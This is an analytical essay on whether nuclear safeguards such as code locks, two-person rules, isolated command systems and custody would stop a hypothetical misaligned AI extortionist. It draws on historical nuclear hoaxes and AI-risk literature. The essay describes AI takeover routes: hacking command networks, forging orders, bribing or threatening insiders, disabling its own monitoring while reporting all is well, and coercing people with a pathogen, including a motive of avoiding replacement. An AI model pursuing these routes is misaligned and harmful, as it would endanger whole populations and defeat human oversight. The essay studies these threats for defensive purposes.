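# Weapon-side safeguards against an AI extortionist: code locks, two-person rules, isolated command systems and custody

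## What an extortionist needs, and what acting on the weapon can take away

Nuclear extortion is a demand for money or political concessions under threat of setting off a nuclear weapon. Governments have received such threats since at least 1970, and nearly all have been hoaxes. A government can act on the extortionist by negotiating, tracing the source of the threat, making an arrest or threatening to strike back. It can also act on the weapon by locking it, guarding it, keeping its controls off outside networks and requiring two people for every critical step. These measures, called weapon-side safeguards, make a weapon or its material harder to take or use, whoever the adversary is.

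The people who designed these safeguards had terrorists, thieves and rogue officers in mind, not AI. An AI extortionist would be a misaligned AI system (one with aims its makers did not intend) that demands concessions by threatening to use, or cause the use of, a weapon of mass destruction. There is no recorded case, though Anthropic, an AI developer, has seen models resort to blackmail in staged tests. Very little has been published on how a code lock or a two-person rule would fare against such a system, so anyone who wants an answer has to combine the long record on human extortionists with a newer, largely speculative literature on AI.

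### The threats so far

In 1970 someone left a note on the windshield of the mayor of Orlando, Florida, claiming that a uranium bomb was hidden in the city and demanding money and safe passage abroad. Cameron Reed, in an account based on a 2012 American Physical Society talk, writes that an expert judged the drawing in a follow-up note roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for such a letter. The police eventually matched the handwriting to a 14-year-old boy's. Gizmodo reports that he demanded $1 million and that there was another threat, against Chicago, in March 1973.

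A hoax in Boston led the US government to change how it handled nuclear threats. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) recounts that in May 1974 the FBI received a letter demanding $200,000 and threatening to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in the city if the money wasn't paid. Officials told William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, to assemble a team and look for the bomb. The search went badly. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two US nuclear security officials, write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that scientists and equipment arrived at different airports, and that the team lacked even a power drill to fit radiation detectors into its rented vans. In a memorandum on November 18, 1974, Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission made its Nevada office responsible for finding lost or stolen weapons and responding to bomb threats.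 The Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) grew out of that memorandum.

Some of the later letters were harder to dismiss. In 1975 someone demanded $30 million for not destroying New York, and enclosed a drawing that showed real knowledge of nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom at the drop site, but nobody collected it. That November, a writer calling himself "Fision" told the president of Union Oil that he had hidden a 20-kiloton device on company property around Los Angeles. NEST searched and found nothing, and the FBI caught him. The 1979 case in Wilmington, North Carolina, did involve nuclear material. An employee of a General Electric plant took about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and threatened to send vials of it to the press and anti-nuclear groups unless he was paid $100,000. NEST's scientists and Murray Miron,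 a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, inferred from the letter that its writer probably worked at the plant and had no technical training. They were right, and after his arrest he led the authorities to the cans of uranium in a nearby field.

Richelson counts more than 100 threats and incidents that NEST evaluated between 1974 and 1996, about a dozen of which led to a deployment. Reed counts about 350, virtually all of them hoaxes, but starts in 1970 and includes threats against reactors.

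In these cases the fake ransom, the handwriting comparison and Miron's profile were all aimed at the extortionist. The search vans were aimed at the weapon, but only after the extortionist had put it in place or claimed to have. It is hard to deal with a weapon that late. In August 1980 a man who wanted $3 million left a conventional bomb, containing nearly half a ton of dynamite, at Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe. Technicians studied and X-rayed it for more than 30 hours before they tried to disarm it. Their attempt triggered one of its booby traps, and the explosion demolished a large part of the building. Locks, guards and vaults act before anyone has to search for a weapon.

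### When yielding pays

Extortion works only if the victim anticipates violence and can avoid it by giving in, two conditions that the economist Thomas Schelling named in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. A threat gives someone no reason to comply if he expects to be harmed whatever he does.

A short calculation makes this exact. Let q be the chance, as the government sees it, that the extortionist has a working weapon. If he has one, c_refuse is the chance that he uses it after a refusal, and c_comply the chance that he uses it even though the government gave in. L is the loss from an attack and D the cost of meeting the demand. Refusing then costs q × c_refuse × L on average. Complying costs D for certain, plus q × c_comply × L for the risk that remains. Yielding pays only if

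q × (c_refuse − c_comply) × L > D

Suppose L = 100, D = 10, c_refuse = 0.6 and c_comply = 0.1. The two chances differ by 0.5, so the left side is 50q, which exceeds 10 only when q is above 0.2. A government that puts q at 0.3 expects to lose 18 by refusing and 13 by complying, so it does better to comply. At q = 0.1, it expects to lose 6 by refusing and 11 by complying, so it does better to refuse. Weapon-side safeguards lower q, because the harder it is to get a working weapon, the less likely the person making the demand is to have one.

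The closest published result to this inequality is in Ellingsen's King's College London thesis, *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice* (2009). Ellingsen's government can concede, dismiss the threat, or use force, which stops the attack with probability P. Conceding is better than force only if the probability it assigns to the weapon being real exceeds C / (T × (1 − P)), where C is the cost of conceding and T the cost of an attack. This is the inequality above with c_refuse set to 1 − P and c_comply set to zero. Setting c_comply to zero is a strong assumption. It holds if the government judges that the extortionist wants the concession more than the explosion. If he wants the explosion more, he detonates the weapon even after the government concedes, and no value of q makes conceding worthwhile. Ellingsen doubts that a group willing to kill a hundred thousand people could persuade anyone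 that it would keep a bargain, and he concludes that force is almost always the right reply. He also describes a "fake blackmail", in which the attacker has already decided to strike and makes a demand he expects the government to reject, to shift some of the blame.

How much a lower q helps depends heavily on L. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.02, so a safeguard that cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1 no longer changes the decision. In real cases the gap between L and D can be even larger. Ellingsen cites an estimate by Matthew Bunn and colleagues that a ten-kiloton bomb at Grand Central station in New York would kill half a million people and do more than $1 trillion in direct damage. If L is $1 trillion, D is the $200,000 demanded in the Boston letter, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is about one in 2.5 million, and a government ought to pay almost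 anyone who sends a threat. It is more sensible to read D as mostly something other than the money, including the loss of standing and, with hundreds of letters on file, the encouragement to the next extortionist. Safeguards alone can therefore settle whether to pay only where D is substantial or where they push q very close to zero.

### An extortionist made of software

The inequality does not depend on the extortionist being human. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, lists deception, persuasion, cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation among the capabilities through which AI systems might cause mass harm. A system with these capabilities could run many copies of itself at once, on machines in several countries, and could work much faster than the officials dealing with it. But it would have no body, so to turn a key,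 carry a warhead or cut a fence it would need a machine it could reach over a network, or a person it had deceived, paid or frightened.

Arrest is the first countermeasure to weaken against an AI extortionist. It ended the Union Oil and Wilmington cases because the trail in each led to a man, and in Wilmington the man's letter revealed where he worked. If the trail leads to a server, seizing it leaves the AI's other copies running. A deadline of minutes would also leave no time for a search. NEST's planners worried for decades about getting search teams across the country in time, and in 2005 the government began stationing them in several cities.

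The difficulty with retaliation is that it needs something the adversary is afraid to lose. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) began from the point that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. He listed ways around this, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. A machine may not need them. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe that a computer will not take into account whether executing a nuclear threat is irrational unless someone builds it to do so. They gave over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When an automated system backed the threat, the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia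 would launch, and the parliamentarians were nine points more likely to favour backing down.

That experiment is at most suggestive about an AI extortionist, because it concerned a state automating its own launch decision, not an AI acting for itself, and the effects were modest. On average, the parliamentarians did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their own estimates, partly because one cannot bargain with a computer as one can with a person.

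Arrest and retaliation could still have some effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI wins human partners by offering engineering instructions to foreign governments, ideally ones with little to lose. Human partners can be imprisoned, and a government that helps can suffer reprisals. The paper also considers an AI that expects people to try to shut it down. If such an AI minds being shut down, it too has something to lose.

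Being software also puts the extortionist at a disadvantage. Ellingsen argues that a blackmailer who wants concessions must hand over the weapon at the end, because otherwise he can come back with fresh demands. An AI whose leverage is stolen access, and which may have copies elsewhere, has no obvious way to hand anything over. If the government recognises this, c_comply stays high, the gap between the two chances narrows, and refusal looks better. Whether this outweighs the fear that the AI will carry out its threat is a matter of judgement, since no numbers exist to settle it. How the AI could get a weapon in the first place can be assessed with more confidence.

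### Five routes, four safeguards

Analysts of nuclear terrorism have asked that about people for half a century. Blair and Brewer (1977), in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, complained that policy dwelt almost entirely on home-made bombs from stolen material. They wanted safeguards to deny terrorists any nuclear capability, "real or apparent", and they added stolen weapons, illicit launches and spurious orders to the list of dangers. Adapted to an adversary with no hands, the list comes to five routes:

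1. Remote seizure: the AI breaks into the electronics that control a weapon and operates it from a distance.
2. Forged orders: it sends a crew a false order, and the crew believes it and does the rest.
3. Recruited insiders: it gets help from people with authorised access, who may or may not know whom they are helping.
4. A newly made weapon: it has people or automated equipment build one from scratch.
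5. A bluff: it has no weapon and claims to have one.

The newly made weapon need not be nuclear. Litwak, in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that whether terrorists buy, steal or build a nuclear bomb, the weapon or the material in it comes from some state. States can guard what they own, but a pathogen may not belong to any state. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which collects published scenarios of humans losing control of AI, includes one from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in which an AI secretly prepares a biological attack and then releases a lethal, highly contagious virus.

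Schelling and Ellingsen differ on how easily a real threat can be told from a bluff. Schelling, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Terrorists with nuclear weapons* (2005), believed that a group with a real bomb could prove it, and would gain more from keeping the bomb intact than from using it. Ellingsen is more doubtful because every proof carries a risk. A sample of the material may reveal where it came from, and a film of the workshop may reveal where it is. But a bluffer does not need to convince anyone fully. In October 2001 the CIA told President George W. Bush of a source's report that terrorists might have a nuclear weapon, possibly headed for New York. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the operation that followed lasted almost four years and had a list of more than 900 places to check, but never turned up a worrying reading. Nobody was making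 demands in that case, but it suggests how little evidence it takes to keep q above zero.

Four safeguards obstruct these routes. The code lock on a nuclear weapon is a permissive action link (PAL), a device in or attached to the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Under the two-person rule, no one may reach a weapon or perform a critical step without a second authorised person.

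Isolation protects nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings, decisions and orders. The simplest form of isolation is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside world. Authentication codes, used alongside isolation, are secret values that let a crew check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Custody means keeping weapons or weapon material in continuous physical possession, guarded and accounted for.

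Their intended coverage looks like this; how well each performs is a separate matter.

| Route | Code lock | Two-person rule | Isolated command system | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote seizure | Yes: arming needs the code | Where a step needs two people's hands | Yes: its main purpose | No |
| Forged orders | Yes, if the crew does not already hold the code | Yes: two people check the order | Yes: the forger needs a channel and a valid authentication code | No |
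| Recruited insiders | Yes: reaching the weapon is not enough | Yes: its main purpose | Little: the insider is past the barrier | Yes: guards and accounts expose a theft |
| Newly made weapon | No | Only where people handle guarded material | No | Nuclear material, but few pathogens |
| Bluff | Only if officials can confirm the lock is intact | Only indirectly | Only if officials can rule out an intrusion | Only if officials can account for every weapon |

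The safeguards help least in the last two rows. A lock on an existing warhead does nothing about a virus grown in a laboratory, and no safeguard stops anyone from sending a threat. Safeguards help against a bluff only to the extent that officials can check them and trust the result.

The rows also depend on one another. An insider can carry something across an air gap or help make a false order look genuine, so recruiting one insider might weaken the safeguards in several rows. An AI that can't act physically would have more reason than most adversaries to look for an insider.

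## Three views of how far the safeguards hold

The experts whose work is most relevant to these four safeguards were asking related questions: what makes a good lock, whether governments will let machines decide on nuclear war, whether AI could wipe out humanity, and how an AI takeover might unfold. Their answers support three views. The first is that software cannot get at the parts of a weapon that matter. The second is that the safeguards depend on networks and people, and an AI could get at both. The third is that a capable AI would leave the guarded weapons alone and make something else.

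### Software cannot reach what matters

The clearest principle behind this view comes from computer security. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a set of slides from his time at AT&T Labs, Bellovin (2004) asked what designers of ordinary security systems could learn from the code locks on nuclear weapons. His answer was to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it", which means working out what every detonation has to pass through and putting the lock there. He also drew from the technical literature that the lock should work regardless of what most of the weapon's other parts are doing, and that it should interrupt something all weapons of that class have in common. The secret that opens the lock should be kept outside it, so that a thief who takes the lock apart learns nothing about how to arm the weapon.

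Bellovin's principle applies directly to AI, though he was not writing about it. An AI intruder is worrying largely because it can look for a way around a safeguard by searching huge amounts of code for a flaw or trying thousands of approaches at once. There is no way around a lock on a path that every detonation must take. If the code is not on any machine the AI can read, the AI has to guess it, and intelligence helps little in guessing a random number, particularly when too many wrong guesses permanently disable the weapon.

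Real locks may not fully follow the principle. Bellovin had never held a security clearance, and he ended his slides by admitting that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. The adversaries he listed were enemy countries, terrorists, America's own allies, and US troops who had gone rogue or come under pressure. Troops under pressure matter most here, since an AI could be applying the pressure. A code that isn't in the weapon also has to be kept somewhere else, so the lock protects the weapon only as well as people protect the code. Bellovin describes the US codes as moderately widely distributed, although in encrypted form.

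Singer (2026), who writes on war and technology, supports the same view with an argument about the people who give the orders. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* responds to research such as a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Singer argues that no government is likely to give a machine that decision. Such a machine would have to withstand false data from opponents, and it would have no real nuclear wars to learn from. US law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch.

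He puts more weight on politics than on law, because governments can change or ignore laws. He argues that leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less inclined to do so than elected politicians. In China the authority to launch belongs to one man. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little to gain from giving such decisions to AI. They want AI for finding and hitting moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

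If Singer is right, an AI extortionist will have no machine with launch authority to take over, which rules out the easiest kind of remote seizure. But refusing to give an AI a weapon does not stop it from taking one, and Singer does not discuss stolen warheads, forged orders or bribed guards. He also writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. That counts against his view, because a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard if an adversary can control what that human sees.

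*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the study that looks most like direct support for this view. It comes from the RAND Corporation, a US think tank with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. The study examines how AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons, and in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it reports "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

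That finding rests on what happens after the weapons go off, not on how well locks and guards work. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, he writes, would most likely fail to kill everyone. People live too far apart to target, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The argument assumes the AI controls every nuclear weapon on Earth, but an extortionist needs only one, so the finding offers hardly any reassurance about extortion.

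### An AI can reach the networks and the people

RAND's researchers did consider how an AI might get nuclear weapons used, and their analysis fits this second view better. The Sociable lists the three routes they considered. A government could deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decisions, the possibility Singer dismisses. An AI could deceive the people in charge, either with messages that convince them a strike is necessary or with manipulated technical data and signals. Or it could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks.

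The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that RAND's full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. On its reading, RAND stops short of calling them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The Observatory campaigns on this danger and wants RAND to redo the study, so its summary is a critic's. The route through unauthorised control also depends on an imagined future in which nuclear safeguards are weak, and this does not amount to a finding that they are weak now.

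Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. An extortionist needs less. It doesn't have to want extinction or keep running without people, because it needs people alive to make concessions. It has to hide only until it is ready to announce its demand. It still needs control of a weapon and the ability to persuade, but it may get control of the weapon by persuading the right people.

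Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes how hard it is to say where the nuclear command system ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many other military networks, platforms and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. Isolation has to hold across all of them. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of an overlooked link to the outside, the chance of at least one such link would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

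The 1 per cent is invented, and an intruder who found the link would be inside only one system, quite possibly one that can't launch anything. Still, the sum shows why it isn't enough to know that most of the command system is isolated. In a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) count expanded vulnerabilities in nuclear forces and new ways nuclear weapons could come to be used among the risks of commercial technology. They also see opportunities, including greater confidence in warnings of an attack.

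An air gap does not stop an AI from reaching the staff. In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, described how an AI might get people to act for it. It could steal money, as North Korea does with cryptocurrency, and use the money to hire people online who don't know whom they are working for. It could also use hacked information to locate individual leaders and threaten their lives. Shulman was discussing takeover in general, not missile bases, but an AI might also pay or threaten a base's guards and technicians, who have bank accounts, phones and families.

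In 1971 the United States offered the Soviet Union the technology for code locks. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. An AI facing that arrangement would have no code to steal. It would have to win over people from three organisations, and their distrust of one another would make that much harder.

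This view is persuasive because the safeguards have to let some people through. Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, which they call the always/never dilemma. A weapon that nobody could fire would not deter anyone, so some people must be able to obtain the codes, crews must obey valid orders, and guards must open doors. An AI does not need to break a lock if it can get one of these people to open it.

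Yet reaching somebody is only the first step. The Wilmington thief was an insider, and his uranium was still useless for a bomb. An AI with access to a maintenance network does not have a warhead, and one that has fooled one officer must still get past the second. Shulman told Patel that no tool of persuasion is a magic weapon and that people put up a lot of resistance. His case rests on an AI using many tools together, which it would have to do against a well-run safeguard because several things must go right at the same place and time.

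### The extortionist picks a different weapon

The rest of Shulman's account moves away from nuclear weapons entirely. Patel had asked him for concrete ways misaligned AIs could disempower humanity, and Shulman considered what a system with enormous mental resources but almost no equipment would do.

It would start with computers. The tools people use to train, monitor and restrain an AI are software on servers. An AI that broke into those servers could disable its own supervision while its owners kept receiving reports that all was well. People could still destroy the servers, though, so the AI would need some hard power. Shulman expects it to prefer steps that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as stealing money, hiring people and designing a pathogen. He says that of all weapons of mass destruction, biological ones depend least on large amounts of physical equipment, such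 as uranium mines and centrifuges. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed roughly 50,000 people and in his view did not develop very much, but he thinks modern biotechnology is far more potent and that advanced AI would take it much further.

In the bargaining that follows, a government would have to decide whether to destroy the AI's server farms after the AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's citizens. Patel objected that a government ought to prefer even those deaths to losing power completely, since takeover was the AI's aim all along. Shulman replied that officials would not see the choice so clearly. They would be weighing certain death now against a demand not to interfere while the AI built its own infrastructure, and the AI would also promise good treatment, perhaps truthfully.

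In one version of the scenario, the AI develops a countermeasure and then releases a pathogen that will kill people soon but not immediately. Those who surrender live and everyone else dies. People could then see that giving in brings safety, which most extortionists cannot show. In the earlier inequality, q × (c_refuse − c_comply) × L > D, q is close to 1 once people see who dies and who is spared, c_refuse is near 1, and c_comply is near 0. The condition reduces to roughly L > D, which almost any demand meets when a whole population is at stake, though the AI could still return with a second pathogen and a larger demand.

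How far this weakens the case for nuclear safeguards depends on how hard the alternative weapon is to make. Suppose an AI tries four routes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of seizing a weapon remotely, 1 per cent of succeeding with a forged order, 2 per cent of getting a weapon through insiders, and 10 per cent of having a pathogen made. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12.8 per cent. Perfect nuclear safeguards would only reduce that to 10 per cent. If the chance of having the pathogen made were instead 0.1 per cent, the total would be about 3.2 per cent, and perfect nuclear safeguards would cut it to 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but two people who agree about the strength of nuclear locks could still disagree about whether to spend money on them because they disagree about how hard it is to make a pathogen.

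RAND's study supports this view more than its headline suggests. Vermeer writes that his team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, but an extortionist has no reason to care about those last communities. His team's other plausible threat, the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases, also involves nothing that a code lock protects. However, it would be poorly suited to extortion, because the AI would need a few hundred megatons of gas and would have to evade international monitoring while having it made.

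The Existential Risk Observatory objects more broadly to RAND's approach, arguing that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and led the country to surrender. The comparison is generous to the AI, because the German army was already in the country and could bomb another city and occupy the place afterwards. A population might be less ready to give in to an AI with one pathogen and no army.

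Accounts also differ on who would do the laboratory work. According to the Observatory, RAND thought an AI would need generally capable robots, and overlooked the simpler option of hiring people. But the passage The Sociable quotes allows for either robots or human help. An AI that needed human help would have to recruit people for this work too, but it could look among scientists, contractors and criminals anywhere in the world, and would not need to find someone who works with warheads.

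Shulman's scenario makes the strong assumption that an AI has gained biological skills at or beyond the limit of human ability during a very rapid growth in AI capabilities. When Patel asked how likely a forcible takeover of any kind was, Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day, but he gave no separate estimate for extortion. He also thinks that a patient AI might do better to stay hidden while unsuspecting people built the robots and factories it needed. Threats make more sense for an AI that moves early, perhaps because it expects a newer system to replace it.

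Moving early is risky for such an AI because it still needs people to keep the electricity on. RAND's researchers argued, in The Sociable's account, that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people. Shulman answers that an AI might not mind losing most of its copies if it had a hidden "seed" of equipment that could rebuild industry without human help, but he calls this a very extreme technological demand. Without such a seed, an AI that released a contagious and highly lethal virus would probably destroy itself too, and a government that knew this would have some reason to doubt the threat. A single nuclear weapon would destroy one city but leave the power stations elsewhere running, so an AI that still depended on people might want one after all, even if a pathogen were easier to get.

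### The questions that divide them

The three views differ less over what an AI might try than over six questions about what would happen when it did.

1. Can anyone open the lock without the code? If not, a stolen weapon is useless as a nuclear explosive even to an AI that has hired the thieves. If a skilled team could do it with enough time and the right tools, the lock buys time for someone to recover the weapon.
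2. Can software reach the command system? Singer's argument covers only the access that governments choose to give. What remains is whether an intruder could get in uninvited, and whether getting into one of the hundred-odd systems would bring it any closer to a launch.
3. Can an AI turn two people together? The two-person rule works best when the two would respond differently to the same approach. A forged order that looks genuine to one officer may look just as genuine to the other.
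4. Does custody hold against hired hands? Guards and vaults exist to stop human thieves, but an AI might give its thieves better planning, more money and better information than the guards have prepared for.
5. Would another weapon serve as well? The easier it is to make a pathogen, and the more believable the threat to release it, the less it matters how well governments protect their warheads.
6. Can a government tell whether its safeguards have held? An AI that had broken into some minor military network could show off that access and claim to have much more. Officials who could not check the claim quickly might give in to a bluff, even if every lock and every guard had done its job.

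## Whether a nuclear weapon's code lock can be opened without the code

Someone with a stolen warhead and no code could try to guess the code, work around the lock, or get the code from a person or computer that has it. An AI's speed would hardly help it guess the code, and it would need to hire engineers to work around the lock. The greater danger is that it would get the code from the people or computers that hold it. The difficulty also depends on the type of lock. The United States has used at least six kinds since the early 1960s, and the first ones were much weaker than the latest.

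### From combination locks to twelve digits

By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies in Europe, often lightly guarded. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, quotes an account of an inspection that found a German or Turkish aircraft on the runway, loaded with working nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked how he would stop the pilot from taking off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

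The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), also known as National Security Action Memorandum 160, was President Kennedy's order to fix this. He committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. In an attached memo his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

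1. stopping a lone psychotic;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Thieves working for an AI would come under the fourth aim. Wiesner thought nobody could fully achieve it until engineers had developed a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and he recommended research on such a weapon. In the meantime he proposed a crash programme using available equipment. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Weapons that couldn't easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. He had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon. Kennedy chose the widest of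 five options, with an estimated cost of $23.4 million and a completion date of August 1964.

Writers disagree about whom Kennedy's advisers feared most. Anderson puts an unhinged American officer at the top of Wiesner's list. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the locks were for weapons that allies or invaders might capture, and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Wiesner's memo partly supports both views. It lists protection against a psychotic person first, but as the easiest aim and one the government had already partly met. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, reports that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963)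 gave the programme top priority.

The American military was slow to adopt code locks. Many officers resented the suggestion that civilians couldn't trust them, and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. According to Bellovin, they accepted the locks because locked weapons could go close to the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and in 1981 half of the locks in service were mechanical.

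The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified document, describes the types then in use. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) adds two more and records which ones limit the number of attempts. Together they give this picture:

| Type | Code | Limit on wrong tries | Weapons in the 1975 list |
|---|---|---|---|
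| Mechanical lock | One five-digit combination | None recorded | Demolition charges, older artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | One four-digit code | None recorded | Pershing missile |
| Category B | One four-digit code, which aircrew could enter from the cockpit | Later versions only | Several types of bomb |
| Category C | One six-digit code | Yes | None |
| Category D | Six six-digit codes, any of which allows arming | Yes | Some B61 bombs, Lance missile, newer artillery shells |
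| Category F | Several twelve-digit codes | Yes | None |

Having several codes let commanders release one group of weapons without releasing the rest. Short codes were a weakness, because a four-digit lock has only 10,000 possible settings, and someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Limited-try lockout made up for this by blocking further entries after a set number of mistakes. On the newest locks, too many mistakes disable the weapon, and it has to go back to the factory for rebuilding. An intruder could use this feature to put the owner's weapons out of action.

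### What safety devices don't do

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, defines use control as the measures that permit authorised use and protect against deliberate unauthorised use. A modern warhead also contains safety devices, which are easy to mistake for locks but protect against accidents. The main one is the strong link, a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that fire the weapon unless it receives one particular pattern of pulses. Each firing system has two strong links, one that responds to a deliberate human input and one that responds to the expected flight path. Weak links fail early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before a strong link can fail.

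Safety requirements state that, before anyone enables the weapon, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. These limits cover events such as lightning, fires and crashes, so they don't measure how well the weapon would resist a thief. Bellovin points out that the pattern for the human input isn't even classified. It only has to be something a burning aircraft is extremely unlikely to produce, whereas a PAL code has to stay unknown to people who are trying to find it.

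The handbook specifies that the weapon cannot store the human-input signal and that a person must enter it, but an AI could hire someone to do so. Anderson describes American practice as requiring three conditions before a warhead detonates: the president has authorised it, the weapon has sensed the right surroundings, and the officer in charge clearly intends it. A thief who wanted to detonate the weapon would supply the intent himself. The sensors would make a stolen missile warhead awkward to use away from its missile, though Bellovin doesn't count on them against a deliberate adversary. The remaining condition is authorisation, which the code enforces.

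### Guessing the code

If a lock has codes of d digits, accepts k different codes and allows t attempts, the chance of guessing a valid code is very close to

t × k / 10^d

provided that whoever set the codes chose them at random. The real number of attempts is secret, so suppose it is ten. A category D lock, with six valid codes out of a million, then opens with probability 10 × 6 / 1,000,000, or 6 in 100,000. A twelve-digit lock with one valid code opens with probability 10 / 10^12, or 1 in 100 billion.

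The difference can decide whether an extortion demand is worth paying. In the earlier calculation, with an attack costing $1 trillion and a demand of $200,000, it was worth paying whenever the chance of a working weapon was above about one in 2.5 million. If a thief can only guess the code, the chance is still above that threshold for a weapon with a six-digit code, but far below it for one with a twelve-digit code. The chance of opening at least one weapon rises roughly in proportion to the number stolen. Ten tries at each of 100 stolen category D weapons would give about a 0.6 per cent chance of success, and would lock nearly all of them.

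Faster computation does not make the code easier to guess. A computer that could check a billion codes a second would go through every six-digit code in a thousandth of a second and every twelve-digit code in about 17 minutes, but the only way to find out whether a code is right is to enter it in the lock, which accepts no more entries after ten mistakes. Bank cards are protected in the same way. A four-digit PIN would be hopeless as an encryption key, but it protects a card reasonably well because a thief gets only a few attempts.

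A longer code would give some protection even if the limit on attempts failed, but soldiers have to be able to enter it. Anderson reports that the US weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions. Twelve digits carry about as much information as a 40-bit key, which is far too short for modern encryption. The lock's security therefore depends on keeping the check inside tamper-resistant hardware. Bellovin's principle that the secret should stay outside the lock reduces the danger, but the lock must still contain something that distinguishes a right code from a wrong one. If an intruder could copy that and test codes on his own computer, the limit on attempts would no longer apply, and an AI's speed would become an advantage.

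### Working around the lock

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver made the strongest public claim about the best locks in a 1987 study, which Anderson quotes. According to them, the belief at the time was that someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory would still be unable to detonate it without the code. If that is right, an AI that made hired thieves as capable as professional weapons scientists would still fail. To succeed, it would need more technical ability than the laboratories have, while working through people who handle the weapon on its instructions.

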